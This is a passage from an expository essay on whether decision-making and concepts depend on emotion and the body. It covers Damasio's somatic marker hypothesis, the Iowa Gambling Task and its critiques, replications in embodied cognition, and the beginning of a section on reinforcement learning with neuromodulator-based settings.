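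He also had trouble with small choices. He needed about two hours to get ready for work, and he could spend hours deciding where to eat, discussing each restaurant's seating plan, menu and management. He would not part with five broken television sets. Yet he scored average or better on tests of intelligence and memory, and he gave reasonable answers when psychologists presented him with social and moral problems.

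*The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) described the same combination in other patients with damage to this region ("ventromedial patients" from here on). Their language, attention, memory and logic were normal, but they planned badly and chose unsuitable friends, partners and activities. They also showed little emotion in situations that provoke it in most people.

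Damasio's group tested this last observation by showing people pictures and measuring their skin conductance, which rises when arousal makes a person sweat slightly. Healthy people, and patients with damage elsewhere in the brain, responded to pictures of mutilation or social catastrophe and hardly at all to landscapes. Ventromedial patients responded to neither. They still responded normally to a loud noise or a deep breath, so their sweat glands and the nerves controlling those glands were working. They had apparently lost the link between what a scene means and how the body reacts to it.

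Damasio inferred that the loss of emotion was an important cause of the bad decisions. The psychologists Maia and McClelland (2005) later pointed out that the brain damage might have caused the two problems separately. The ventromedial region contains nearly a dozen distinct areas, and a tumour or an injury usually damages several of them, so one patient can lose two independent abilities.

### How a somatic marker is supposed to work

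In Damasio's hypothesis, a somatic marker is a bodily signal, learnt from past outcomes, that biases a choice. He used "somatic" to include the internal organs and the body's chemistry as well as the muscles. Suppose a woman once lost her savings through a charming but unreliable business partner, and someone similar now makes her an offer.

1. **Learning.** When the first partnership failed, she was distressed. Her ventromedial cortex stored a link between that kind of situation and that kind of bodily state. It holds only the link, while other parts of the brain hold the facts.
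2. **Recall.** The new offer brings to mind what she knows about such partnerships, including how they can end. At almost the same moment the stored link sets off the old emotional response, through regions such as the amygdala.
3. **Bodily state.** In what Damasio called the body loop, her heart, gut or muscles change and her brain senses the change. In the "as-if body loop", the brain areas that sense the body take on the same pattern directly, and the body itself does nothing.
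4. **Marking.** The pattern occurs together with the thought of the new partnership and marks it as bad. She may notice this as a feeling of alarm. It may also stay unconscious and bias her thinking, for example through the brain chemical dopamine.
5. **Reasoning.** She rejects the marked option quickly and thinks carefully about the others.

Damasio thought that emotion helps logic because of this last step. Someone with ten options, each with ten possible outcomes, has a hundred outcomes to weigh, but only twenty if eight of the options drop out at once. He argued that without markers, all the options look about equally good, so the person must work through them slowly, as Elliot did with restaurants, or choose at random or on impulse. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa had made a related suggestion in 1987, that emotion is one of nature's ways of dealing with the frame problem.

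The as-if loop greatly changes what the hypothesis implies for machines, because a decision made through it is embodied only in the weak sense, which a computer might match without a body. Damasio thought that the body loop evolved first but that people may now use the as-if loop more often.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

Ventromedial patients did so well on ordinary tests that Damasio's group needed a new one. In 1994 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues introduced a card game, now called the Iowa Gambling Task. The player receives 2,000 dollars in play money and chooses cards from four decks. The player wins money on every card, but some cards also carry a penalty. The experimenter tells the player to make as much money as possible, but does not say that the game will end after 100 cards.

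The order of the cards is fixed. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* sets out the opening sequence, from which one can work out a player's balance on each deck:

| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties in the first ten cards | Balance after eight cards | Balance after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (bad) | $100 | Five, of $150 to $350, total $1,250 | +$150 | −$250 |
| B (bad) | $100 | One, of $1,250 | +$800 | −$250 |
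| C (good) | $50 | Five, of $50 each, total $250 | +$250 | +$250 |
| D (good) | $50 | One, of $250 | +$400 | +$250 |

A player who takes ten cards from a bad deck therefore gains 1,000 dollars and loses 1,250, an average loss of 25 dollars a card, while ten from a good deck gain the player 500 and lose 250, an average profit of 25 dollars a card. Taking all 100 cards from the bad decks would lose the player 2,500 dollars, more than the loan. But the bad decks are attractive at first, and deck B is easily the best of the four until its ninth card.

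In the first experiment, 44 healthy people tried all the decks and gradually moved to the good ones. Six ventromedial patients kept returning to the bad decks, lost the whole loan and had to borrow more. In 1996 the group repeated the game with seven patients and twelve healthy people while recording skin conductance. Everyone showed a skin response after winning or losing. Healthy players also began to show one in the few seconds before they took a card, and it was stronger when they were about to choose a bad deck. The patients never developed this anticipatory response.

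A healthy player might sweat before drawing from a bad deck only because she has worked out that it is bad. The Iowa group addressed this possibility in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), with ten healthy players and six patients. They stopped the game after 20 cards, and every ten cards after that, to ask what the player knew and felt about it. They used the answers to divide the game into periods. Healthy players typically had no idea what was going on until about the 50th card, then had a hunch, and from about the 80th card could explain which decks were good and bad.

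The group reported that healthy players began to sweat before bad choices, and to prefer the good decks, while they still had no hunch about which decks were better. *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) reports that about 30% of the healthy players never became able to explain the game but did well anyway, while half the patients could explain it and still chose badly. The Iowa group concluded that unconscious biases guide people before conscious knowledge does, and that knowledge without such biases may not be enough, but the groups were so small that the 30% and the half were only three people each.

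### What players know about the decks

A player may know more than she says in answer to an open question, perhaps because she is unsure of her idea or the question does not bring it to mind. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, therefore repeated the game with 40 healthy students. Half answered the original questions, and their results matched the statistically significant results from 1997. The other half answered a detailed questionnaire at the same points in the game.

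The questionnaire asked players to rate each deck and to name the one they would choose if they had to keep to it. It also asked for the average result they expected from each deck, what it paid, how many cards in ten carried a penalty and how large the average penalty was. From the last three answers Maia and McClelland calculated what the player ought to expect per card:

expected result = gain − (penalties in ten cards ÷ 10) × average penalty

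If a player said that deck B paid 100 dollars per card and took back 1,250 dollars once in ten cards, those figures would give the correct average, 100 − 0.1 × 1,250 = −25 dollars per card.

Maia and McClelland also judged the choices differently, counting a choice as good if it came from one of the two decks with the best average for that player so far. The Iowa group had counted every card from deck A or B as a bad choice, even though a player who has drawn only five cards from deck B has good reason to like it.

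From the first questioning, after 20 cards, most players could identify a good deck by this standard, and more could identify one than chose one. Nearly everyone who chose well could also give figures that justified the choice. Among players not choosing at random, only one did well at some points without such figures, and she could explain her preference in words. Maia and McClelland added that the 1997 finding that players chose well before having any hunch had not been statistically significant.

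Their experiment removes the main reason for thinking that unconscious markers guide players in this game. It does not prove that conscious knowledge guides them, since people can have knowledge without using it, as Maia and McClelland acknowledged. In another task, Bierman, Destrebecqz and Cleeremans (2005) had players pick the "correct" one of two made-up words, which followed different hidden rules. Players improved long before they could state a single relevant rule. But the experimenters asked only how players had made their choices, an open question that can miss tentative knowledge. Unconscious learning also need not involve the body, since the network that read cheques learnt from examples without having one.

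Maia and McClelland had not recorded skin conductance, so they could not compare when it changed with when players gained knowledge. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, measured both skin conductance and knowledge in the same players. Most players began to show partial knowledge around the 20th card, and as a group they played well. Their skin conductance before a choice did not differ between good and bad decks at any stage of the game. This counts against the 1997 claim more directly than the questionnaire does, because the bodily signal that was supposed to guide the players did not appear.

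### The Iowa group's reply

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues answered Maia and McClelland in 2005 in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*. They said the hypothesis was about whether an emotional signal is present, regardless of how much the player consciously knows. Their main evidence had always been the patients, studied before they invented the card game. Some of those patients could say which decks were bad and still chose them. Bechara and colleagues asked why these patients didn't sweat before a bad choice if sweating came from knowing that the choice was bad.

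Maia and McClelland had suggested that brain damage might explain this by cutting both the route from knowledge to action and the route from knowledge to the sweat glands. The patients would then know which decks were bad but neither act on that knowledge nor sweat, even if sweating played no part in a healthy person's choice.

They also proposed that the patients' real difficulty was with reversal learning, the ability to change a response when it is no longer rewarded. In an experiment by Edmund Rolls and colleagues, patients with damage in the lower frontal lobes learnt to touch one pattern on a screen and leave another alone. When the experimenters swapped the rewards, the patients could report the change but did not adapt to it. The card game requires a similar change because deck B pays well at first. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this explanation by shuffling the cards so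 that the bad decks no longer had an early advantage. On the shuffled version, ventromedial patients did about as well as healthy people.

Bechara and colleagues replied that changing a habit requires a signal to stop, and that this signal is a somatic marker. They also noted that the patients left a bad deck after a loss but returned to it sooner and more often than healthy players. Maia and McClelland answered that the ventromedial region connects directly to the striatum, a deeper part of the brain that helps select actions. Damage to the connected part of the striatum also impairs reversal learning. A warning could therefore pass from one region to the other without going through the body.

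The shuffled game is hard to reconcile with the original account of the patients' failure. If they lacked the markers that healthy people need to choose well, they should have failed with the cards in any order. Difficulty with reversal learning may also explain some of their trouble outside the laboratory, since patients who were worse at it tended to cope less well in daily life. It does not so easily explain hours of indecision over restaurants.

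### Whether the signal has to come from the body

Even when players do sweat before a bad choice, they may not be reacting to its being bad. In the original game, the bad decks also have the larger wins and losses. In 2002 Tomb and colleagues changed the payoffs so that the larger sums were in the good decks. Ten cards from a good deck now won 2,250 dollars and lost 1,500, while ten from a bad deck won 250 and lost 1,000. Healthy players preferred the good decks and sweated more before taking a card from them, so the sweating seems to have followed the size of the stakes. Damasio's group suggested that it might reflect a negative marker in the first game and a positive one in the second. If so, the player needs some signal besides sweating to decide whether to take the card.

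Other researchers tested people who receive less information from their bodies. In pure autonomic failure, the nerves that control organs, blood vessels and sweat glands stop working properly. Patients with this disease did better at the card game than healthy people, and patients with spinal cord damage did as well as healthy people. Colombetti observes that these results count against the view that the body outside the brain must react before someone can decide. They do not rule out the as-if loop or a bodily signal that still worked in these patients, such as a chemical one.

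Colombetti objects that Damasio's definition of a marker is so broad that defenders can explain away contrary results. A marker may be a change in heart rate, hormones or muscle tension, or a brain pattern representing a bodily change that never happened. When an experimenter finds good decisions without one of these, a defender can always suggest another. To make the claim testable, Colombetti recommends measuring particular signals and asking which of them matter for which part of a decision.

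Dunn and colleagues reviewed the evidence up to 2006 and concluded that the hypothesis needed more support to remain tenable. Players understood the payoffs better than the Iowa group had assumed, the skin responses could be interpreted in several ways, and few experiments had shown that signals from the body cause better choices. They did find reasonable support for Damasio's account of which brain regions are involved, but that account could be correct even if those regions contribute to decisions without somatic markers.

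Later experiments used other games. Jarrett (2017), in *An influential theory about emotion and decision-making just failed a new test*, reported three studies by Rebecca Wright and Tim Rakow in which players pumped up a balloon on a screen. Each pump earned points, but players lost them all if the balloon burst before they banked them. Players sweated more after a burst, as the hypothesis predicts, but how much they sweated before a decision was unrelated to whether they pumped or banked. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* describes further tests, in a task whose payoffs changed over time, which also failed to support the hypothesis. All these experiments measured skin conductance, so they are evidence against that signal as a guide to choice and weaker evidence about other signals.

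### Several hypotheses under one name

Elliot could not choose a restaurant, yet he rushed into a ruinous partnership. Colombetti argues that Damasio explained these two kinds of failure with two hypotheses and did not distinguish between them. The general hypothesis is that somatic markers are a person's preferences in bodily form, and that someone without them cannot decide at all. The specific hypothesis is that markers make people consider the distant consequences of a choice, and that someone without them decides quickly but shortsightedly.

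She finds that the card game supports neither hypothesis. Contrary to the general hypothesis, ventromedial patients choose cards readily and have clear preferences. Patients with damage to both amygdalae lack even the skin response to winning and losing, and they too keep choosing. The game also fails to test the specific hypothesis, because it does not require foresight. Each penalty comes with the card that causes it, so a player who cared only about the next card would leave the bad decks at the same point as one planning for the whole game. A proper test would offer a choice between a small reward now and a larger one later.

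In *Two Myths About Somatic Markers*, Linquist and Bartol count at least 38 versions of the hypothesis. Damasio and his colleagues sometimes called markers necessary and sometimes only helpful, and they were unclear about whether markers make decisions faster, more accurate or both. The versions also differ on when markers act during a decision. Linquist and Bartol think the evidence from patients suggests that markers act at the beginning or the end, rather than while a person weighs her options. Markers might alert her that there is something to decide, or move her to carry out what she has decided.

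Linquist and Bartol illustrate the first possibility with a child whose mother scolds her for running into the road after a ball. The next time the ball rolls away, a marker could shift her attention from the game to the traffic, and she could then work out how to cross. The same idea might explain why Elliot did well in the laboratory. There, a psychologist presents the problem and supplies the relevant facts, whereas outside the laboratory Elliot had to notice these things for himself. If so, emotion works much like the interrupt that Simon proposed.

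### When less emotion earned more money

Bechara and colleagues accepted that emotion can also lead to bad decisions, and that ventromedial patients do better than healthy people on some tasks. The clearest example is an experiment that Baba Shiv, George Loewenstein and members of the Iowa group published in 2005 as *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*. Players started with $20 and played 20 rounds. In each round they could keep one dollar or invest it on a coin toss, which paid $2.50 if they won and nothing if they lost.

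An invested dollar returns 0.5 × 2.50 = 1.25 dollars on average, so someone who invests every time can expect to finish with 25 dollars, while someone who never invests finishes with 20. The risk of finishing with less than 20 dollars by investing every time is small, about 13%, because eight wins in 20 tosses are enough to get the 20 dollars back.

The 15 patients with damage to brain regions involved in emotion invested in about 84% of the rounds, and the 19 healthy players in about 58%. After losing a toss, the healthy players were much less willing to invest, although the coin and the payoff hadn't changed, while the patients kept investing. The patients finished with an average of $25.70 and the healthy players with $22.80.

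Luck in the coin tosses accounted for more than half of the gap in earnings. Given how often each group invested, the patients would have finished with about $24.20 on average and the other group with about $22.90. The difference in how often they invested is better evidence that the patients played better, because it does not depend on the coin.

The same boldness would have cost them money at slightly different odds. If a winning toss paid 1.80 dollars, an invested dollar would return only 90 cents on average, and a player who always invested could expect to finish with 18 dollars. Fear of losing helps people avoid bad bets but also keeps them from taking good ones. Players in the investment game knew the odds and could calculate whether the bet was good, but in the card game, and in most personal decisions, people must learn the odds from experience. An emotional reaction to past losses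 is more likely to be useful there, though reacting too strongly to the last loss can still mislead.

### What follows for pure reason

If "pure reason" means drawing correct conclusions from facts, a player can use it to work out that deck B loses 25 dollars a card, but this gives the player a reason to avoid the deck only if they also prefer having more money to having less. Every decision-maker needs some way of ranking outcomes, and Damasio was right to object to accounts of rationality that leave this out. The frame problem shows that a decision-maker also needs some quick way of narrowing its options.

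Neither requirement calls for a bodily signal. A short computer program could play the Iowa Gambling Task by recording the average result from each deck, usually taking a card from the deck with the highest average and occasionally trying another. Given enough cards, it would come to choose mostly from C and D. Its averages serve as values for the decks, because they determine its choices, but they involve no bodily signal. A chess program saves time by scoring positions with rules of thumb and ignoring moves that look poor. One could call such a score an artificial somatic marker, but "somatic" would then mean only that the score guides choice.

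The patients show what happens when a human brain loses a part that it relied on, but not that every decision-maker needs that part. They also do not show reason working without values, since Elliot wanted things and acted on what he wanted, often disastrously. His case is therefore weak evidence for claims (a) and (b), that a machine without emotion could not decide well or could do so only up to some level. It is better evidence that a system can pass tests of knowledge and logic and still manage its affairs badly, which matters when judging a machine's decisions by its test results.

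The card-playing program does depend on people in one respect, because its designer chose dollars as the measure of success. Elliot had no such score for choosing a restaurant or a wife. Damasio argues that human values grow out of homeostasis, the regulation that keeps a living body within the limits of survival, and out of the pain and pleasure that go with it. This could be true even if bodily signals play no part in most individual decisions. It would then explain where people's values come from, but leave open whether a machine could get workable values from its designers or from examples, or would need something to lose, like the feeling machines that Damasio later proposed with Kingson Man.

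## From 1999: experiments on whether concepts depend on the body

Damasio's patients could reason about restaurants and money despite weak emotional responses. Other researchers thought the body mattered before any choice arose, because it supplied the concepts people think with. In 1999, the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson set out this idea at length in *Philosophy in the Flesh*, which extended their earlier theory of metaphor, and the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou did so in *Perceptual Symbol Systems*. If concepts can form only in the ways they described, a machine without a body could not have a concept such as "heavy".

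### Metaphors from the body

In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), Lakoff and Johnson argued that ordinary phrases such as "prices rose", "a warm friend" and "a dead-end marriage" reflect how people think as well as how they talk. For them, a conceptual metaphor is a systematic mapping from something people know through their bodies to something they cannot see or touch. In "love is a journey", the lovers correspond to travellers, their relationship to a vehicle and their difficulties to obstacles on the road. Someone who thinks of her marriage as stuck can then reason about it as she would about a stuck car, and ask whether to push it or get out.

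On their account, the simplest metaphors come from experiences that repeatedly occur together. A child who watches someone fill a glass sees the level rise as the amount grows, so she links "more" with "up" long before she hears about rising prices.

Bodily metaphors are common in language, but it is harder to show that people use bodily knowledge whenever they think about something abstract. *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* (Körner, Castillo and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of 97 signs for time in Uruguayan Sign Language. Signs such as "future" and "today" used the front-to-back direction more than the other two directions, which fits the experience of walking towards what lies ahead. But speakers of Aymara, in the Andes, talk and gesture as if the past were in front of them, perhaps because people have seen the past and cannot see the future. Aymara speakers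 also walk forwards, so bodily experience seems to support several metaphors, and a culture settles on one of them.

Handedness provides a better test because it helps separate the influence of the body from that of language. Right-handed people tend to associate the right side of space with good things, while left-handed people tend to associate the left side with them. English idioms such as "right-hand man" favour the right, so left-handers are unlikely to have learnt their preference from them. Even so, left-handers and right-handers seem to mean the same thing when they call a book good.

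Numbers raise a similar doubt. People usually associate small numbers with the left and large ones with the right. But as Körner and colleagues note, which side they associate with 4 and 5 depends on whether the experiment uses numbers from 0 to 5 or from 4 to 9. The meaning of "four" is the same in both cases, so its link to a side is more likely a temporary aid than part of the concept.

Theories that tie meaning closely to the body also have to explain how people understand words in ways that don't rely on it. At the Santa Fe workshop, as Millhouse and colleagues report, the philosopher Guy Dove pointed out that people readily understand an international "body" of scientists, though it has no arms or legs. He called explaining this ability the symbol ungrounding problem. He proposed that learning a language, in which most sounds have no natural connection with their meanings, gives people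 a tool for thinking that depends less on the senses.

### Thinking as partial perception

Many psychologists assumed that the brain turns perceptions into amodal symbols, which keep no trace of the sense they came from, much as the word "kettle" neither looks nor sounds like a kettle. Barsalou objected that nobody had explained how the brain makes this conversion, or how the resulting symbols connect with the world again. He proposed that it doesn't make the conversion at all. His account of a concept such as "kettle" goes roughly like this:

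1. **Perceiving.** A woman sees a kettle, hears it boil and lifts it. Each experience produces a pattern of activity in the brain areas for that sense or movement.
2. **Storing.** Her attention selects parts of the experience, such as the shape of the spout, and neighbouring areas record the patterns for those parts.
3. **Generalising.** Records from many kettles combine into what Barsalou called a simulator, which does the job of a concept.
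4. **Thinking.** When she later hears the word "kettle", the simulator partly restores some of the original patterns. This simulation is sketchy and often unconscious, and it varies with the situation. She may re-create the heat when making tea and the weight when packing for a move.
5. **Combining.** She can put parts of simulations together to think of something new, such as a kettle made of purple glass.

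Barsalou tried to extend the account to abstract concepts such as truth. A person could judge whether "the kettle is on the stove" is true by simulating that scene and comparing it with what they see. A concept such as justice is much harder to build this way.

Barsalou's theory makes concepts embodied only in the weak sense, because the simulation takes place in the brain. Psychologists can test the theory, because if understanding a word uses the relevant sense, switching between senses should take time, as it does in perception. In the experiments that Körner and colleagues review, people were quicker to confirm that a blender can be loud when the previous sentence was about rustling leaves than when it was about tart cranberries. However, words for sounds also tend to occur near one another in speech and writing, and the review cites evidence that both this pattern and simulation affect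 the result.

Experiments on colour gave less stable results. People responded to "raspberry" faster when the correct button was red. When the experimenters added words for things with no typical colour, such as "car", or with an unrelated colour, the advantage remained for single words but disappeared for sentences. If understanding a sentence about raspberries required simulating red, adding other items should not have removed the advantage.

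### Sentences and moving hands

The action-sentence compatibility effect became one of the most cited results in the field. In 2002 Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked people to judge whether sentences made sense. Some described movement towards the reader ("Art handed you the pen") and others movement away ("You handed Art the pen"). To answer yes, participants released a central button and pressed another that was either nearer to the body or farther away.

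People began to move sooner when their hand had to move in the direction the sentence described. Among 35 participants, the difference was 155 milliseconds, and the average response time was about 1,766 milliseconds. Glenberg and Kaschak proposed that understanding "Art handed you the pen" involves simulating the movement, which prepares the arm to move the same way.

Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, tested the effect in 18 laboratories. Both Glenberg and Kaschak took part. Participants heard 40 sensible sentences and 40 scrambled ones, such as "Art the pen handed you", while a coloured square on the screen told them which button to use. The team decided beforehand that an effect below 50 milliseconds would be too small to support the theory, and that one above 100 would agree with earlier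 studies. After exclusions, 1,278 people remained, of whom 903 were in the 12 laboratories that tested native English speakers. The native speakers took these average times, in milliseconds, to lift a finger from the central button:

| Sentence | Response towards the body | Response away from the body |
|---|---|---|
| "Art handed you the pen" | 1,928 | 1,929 |
| "You handed Art the pen" | 1,941 | 1,942 |

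If the effect were real, responses would be faster for the two matching combinations (top left and bottom right) than for the two mismatching ones. The response times for each pair add up to 3,870 milliseconds. The uncertainty was about plus or minus half a per cent of the response time, so the experiment could have detected a much smaller effect than the original. None of the 18 laboratories found a reliable effect.

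Körner and colleagues, who also include Glenberg, argue that the effect is real but small and depends on timing. They cite a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, in which matching movements were faster after a brief delay and slower after a longer one. In the replication, some people may have prepared their hand before understanding the sentence and others afterwards, so a gain for some could have cancelled a loss for others. As evidence, they note that the results in almost every laboratory formed two clusters, one on each side of zero.

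The authors call this explanation speculative. An effect that can run in either direction, depending on when each person prepared, is hard to refute unless the experimenter controls the timing and predicts the direction in advance. *The action-sentence compatibility effect in third person action sentence comprehension* (Cai, Qi and Fan, 2025) adds to the difficulty. It found effects with sentences about other people, but the effect changed from front-to-back to left-to-right when the object was a person's name. It also reversed when the experimenters led participants to take the other person's perspective.

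Even a reliable effect might not come from simulating the event. *Sentence-based mental simulations* points out that the sentences often end with words such as "to you" or "to Andy". Those words alone could suggest a direction just before the hand moves.

The Körner review cites an experiment by Fritz Günther and colleagues in defence of the effect, but the experiment also shows that language can link a word to a direction. Participants learnt an invented word, "mende", from a written definition. Some read that it was a head with implanted electrodes, and others that it was a biomechanical foot. They then judged sentences such as "You scratch your mende" by moving a hand up or down. In two large runs, people responded slightly faster when the movement matched the position of the body part. They had never seen or touched a mende, so the new word must have acquired this link through words they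 already knew.

### A pen between the teeth

Emotion seemed to offer another way to test the body's influence. According to the facial feedback hypothesis, a person's expression affects what she feels, so smiling makes her somewhat happier. In 1988 Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Sabine Stepper had people rate cartoons while holding a pen in their mouths. One group held it between their teeth, which produces something like a smile, and another held it with their lips, which prevents one. On a funniness scale from 0 to 9, the teeth group rated the cartoons 5.14 on average and the lips group 4.32.

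The pen was also meant to keep participants from noticing that they were smiling. Strack (2017) explains in *From Data to Truth in Psychological Science* that someone who notices she is smiling may infer that she must be amused. The researchers wanted to know whether the expression could affect amusement without this inference, so they told participants that the study was about doing tasks with unusual parts of the body.

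Wagenmakers, Beek and colleagues (2016), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in 17 laboratories and analysed data from 1,894 people. The original difference of 0.82 points shrank to 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.16. Nine laboratories found a difference in the expected direction, about as many as chance would produce, and none found one as large as the original. Some defenders of the original result blamed the video camera used to check the pen's position, since it might have made people self-conscious.

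Supporters and critics of the hypothesis, including Strack, then designed a new test together, without a camera. Coles, March and colleagues (2022), in *A multi-lab test of the facial feedback hypothesis*, collected online responses from 3,878 people in 19 countries. Participants thought they were in a study of movement and mental arithmetic. Each person made a happy face and a neutral face by copying a photograph, moving particular facial muscles, or using the pen, and rated their happiness from 1 to 7 after each face. The main analysis kept the 1,504 people who followed the instructions and showed no sign of guessing the purpose.

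Copying a happy face raised happiness by 0.49 points compared with a neutral face, and moving the muscles raised it by 0.40. With the pen the difference was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero, though it rose to 0.14 when the researchers relaxed their inclusion rules. The average effect over all three methods was about as large as that of looking at mildly pleasant photographs.

These results support a modest influence of facial expression on feeling. They leave open whether the influence is direct, because the two methods that worked best were also the ones in which people could most easily tell that they were smiling. They also concern how happy people feel rather than whether they understand what happiness is. A 2010 study by David Havas, Glenberg and colleagues came closer to testing understanding. People read sad and angry sentences more slowly after cosmetic injections paralysed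 their frown muscle, but they could still understand the sentences.

### Motor activity as a by-product

Brain scans showed more consistently that language and movement are connected. When people read "lick", "pick" or "kick", activity increases in brain areas that control the mouth, hand or foot. In 2008 the psychologists Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza argued that this activity might follow understanding without contributing to it. They compared it with the response of Pavlov's dogs, which learnt to salivate at the sound of a bell. The dogs salivate because they have recognised the bell, and salivating does not help them recognise it.

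In the same way, a reader might first understand "kick" through an amodal concept, and activity might then spread to the motor areas for the leg. Mahon and Caramazza also cited patients with apraxia, who lose the ability to use familiar objects after brain damage. Some of them can still name a hammer and say what it is for. Mahon and Caramazza suggested that sensory and motor information fills in an abstract concept on a particular occasion, so someone who lost this information would still have the concept, but a poorer one.

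Defenders answered that motor activity begins within about a fifth of a second of seeing the word, which they thought was too early for a by-product of understanding it. But activity could spread just as quickly from a concept that the brain had only begun to retrieve. Experiments that interfere with the motor system are better evidence. At the Santa Fe workshop, the psychologist Daniel Casasanto cited studies in which magnetic pulses to motor regions impaired people's understanding of related words. This would be surprising if activity in those regions were only a by-product of understanding.

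Teaching experiments also suggest that movement can help understanding. Glenberg and colleagues gave children in their first two years of school a story about a farm, together with a toy farmer, cart and barn. Children who acted out each sentence with the toys understood the story better than children who could see the toys but did not move them. The benefit did not carry over to new stories without toys until the researchers also taught the children to imagine the movements. Acting out the sentences may have helped because it made the children simulate the events, or because it made them work out who did what to whom.

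*Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* distinguishes three possibilities: simulation may be necessary for a concept, useful but not necessary, or neither useful nor necessary. The magnetic-pulse studies are evidence against the third. They cannot show that simulation is necessary, because a person who understands a word less well still understands it. To test necessity, researchers need people who could never have had the relevant experience.

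### What blind people know about colour and sight

In 1985 Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described Kelli, a girl blind from birth. When she was three and someone told her to look up, she raised her hands and kept her head still, whereas sighted children wearing blindfolds turned their faces upwards. If her mother allowed her to touch an object but not to look at it, she tapped it. When she was then allowed to look, she explored it with her hands. She had given "look" a meaning that suited her own body but was still distinct from "touch".

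*Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* reports that people blind from birth acquire concepts very similar to those of sighted people, including concepts of things that others usually learn about by sight. According to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, many blind adults know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle, and they can reason about what causes an object to have its colour.

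People can also acquire some knowledge without sight that seems to come from seeing. Sighted people tend to judge red to be heavier than yellow. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found a weaker form of the same tendency in people who had been blind from early in life. Blind people could have learnt it from how others talk about colour, but the weaker effect suggests that seeing also contributes.

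Blind and sighted people also differ on details that people seldom mention. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which both groups agreed that elephants are larger than cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. It also describes a study in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them into groups.

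*Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* found a similar pattern when participants had to convey concepts in silent gestures. Blind people gestured less often than sighted people for animals and for objects too large to handle, but equally often for objects that people use with their hands. The difference was greatest for animals, which blind people rarely get to explore by touch.

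A defender of Barsalou could accept all this, because a blind person can simulate a banana's shape, weight and smell. The studies therefore refute the view that each concept needs the sense through which most people acquire it, but not the view that a concept needs some sensory content.

### Actions seen by people born without arms

Similarly, according to theories of motor simulation, we understand someone reaching for a cup by unconsciously imitating the reach in our own motor system. If so, someone born without arms, who has never reached with a hand, should have trouble understanding the reach.

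In 2016 Gilles Vannuscorps and Caramazza tested this with five people born with absent or severely shortened arms. Eight experiments compared how well these five and people with typical arms could recognise, predict and remember hand and arm actions. The results varied somewhat between individuals, but overall the five did as well as the comparison group. A defender could suggest that they simulated the actions with the motor areas for their feet, which some people without arms use for eating and writing. But a foot does not move like a hand, so the required simulation would be much less specific.

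In 2023 the same researchers made the task harder by showing actions as a few moving dots. People born without arms recognised arm actions less accurately than leg actions in these displays, but not in ordinary ones. Having made similar movements may therefore help people interpret poor visual information, even though they can usually manage without that experience.

### Which concepts depend on the body

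The evidence supports a causal role for the motor system in understanding concrete actions, most plausibly as an aid when a task is difficult or information is incomplete. It does not support the view that a particular movement, or the ability to make it, is part of the concept. A person born without arms who understands reaching is a counterexample to that view.

Whether colour and other sensory concepts depend on the body turns on what the concept includes. Blind people can learn how colours relate to one another and what they are used for, but they don't know what red looks like. If the concept includes that knowledge, it depends constitutively on sight. That would follow from the definition, though, and would give no reason to expect blind people to reason badly about colour.

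The evidence that concepts depend on the body is weakest for abstract concepts such as justice, number and time. People associate many of these with space, but the associations vary with culture, handedness or the task while the concept stays much the same. Bodily experience may well explain why people first spoke of time as a path, but people can now say "the week ahead" without thinking about walking.

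These findings make it hard to argue that a machine needs human eyes or hands to acquire a given concept. They are weaker evidence about a machine with no senses at all, because Kelli could hear, touch and move, and blind adults have learnt about colour from a community in which most people can see. A learner that had only the community's words would be a better test, so researchers later compared language models' ratings of words with people's sensory and motor ratings.

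## From 2002: emotion and bodily need built into learning agents

Experiments on people can show what a human mind loses without normal emotions or a typical body, but they can't show whether a machine would benefit from something similar. From around 2000, some researchers approached this question by adding emotion and bodily need to the mathematics of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

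At each step, the program, or agent, is in some state, such as a position on a map. It takes an action, which leads to a new state and earns a reward, a number that the designer has usually decided on. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

value = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.9, a reward of 10 that is three steps away adds 7.29 to the value of the current state. The agent begins with poor estimates of value and improves them using the prediction error, which is the difference between what it expected and what happened. A program that plays the Iowa Gambling Task by keeping an average for each deck is a simple agent of this kind.

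### Brain chemicals as settings

How well such an agent learns depends on a few settings, which engineers often choose by trial and error. The neuroscientist Kenji Doya thought this was why most learning robots worked only in laboratories, while even primitive animals adjust to new surroundings without anyone to tune them. Doya (1999), in *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion*, proposed that animals tune themselves with chemicals that act across much of the brain, an idea he developed in a paper of 2002. Dopamine carries the prediction error, and three other chemicals control the settings:

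| Setting | What it controls | Chemical |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | How far each new result changes an estimate | Acetylcholine |
| Randomness | How often the agent tries an option that looks worse | Noradrenaline |
| Time horizon (γ) | How much later rewards count | Serotonin |

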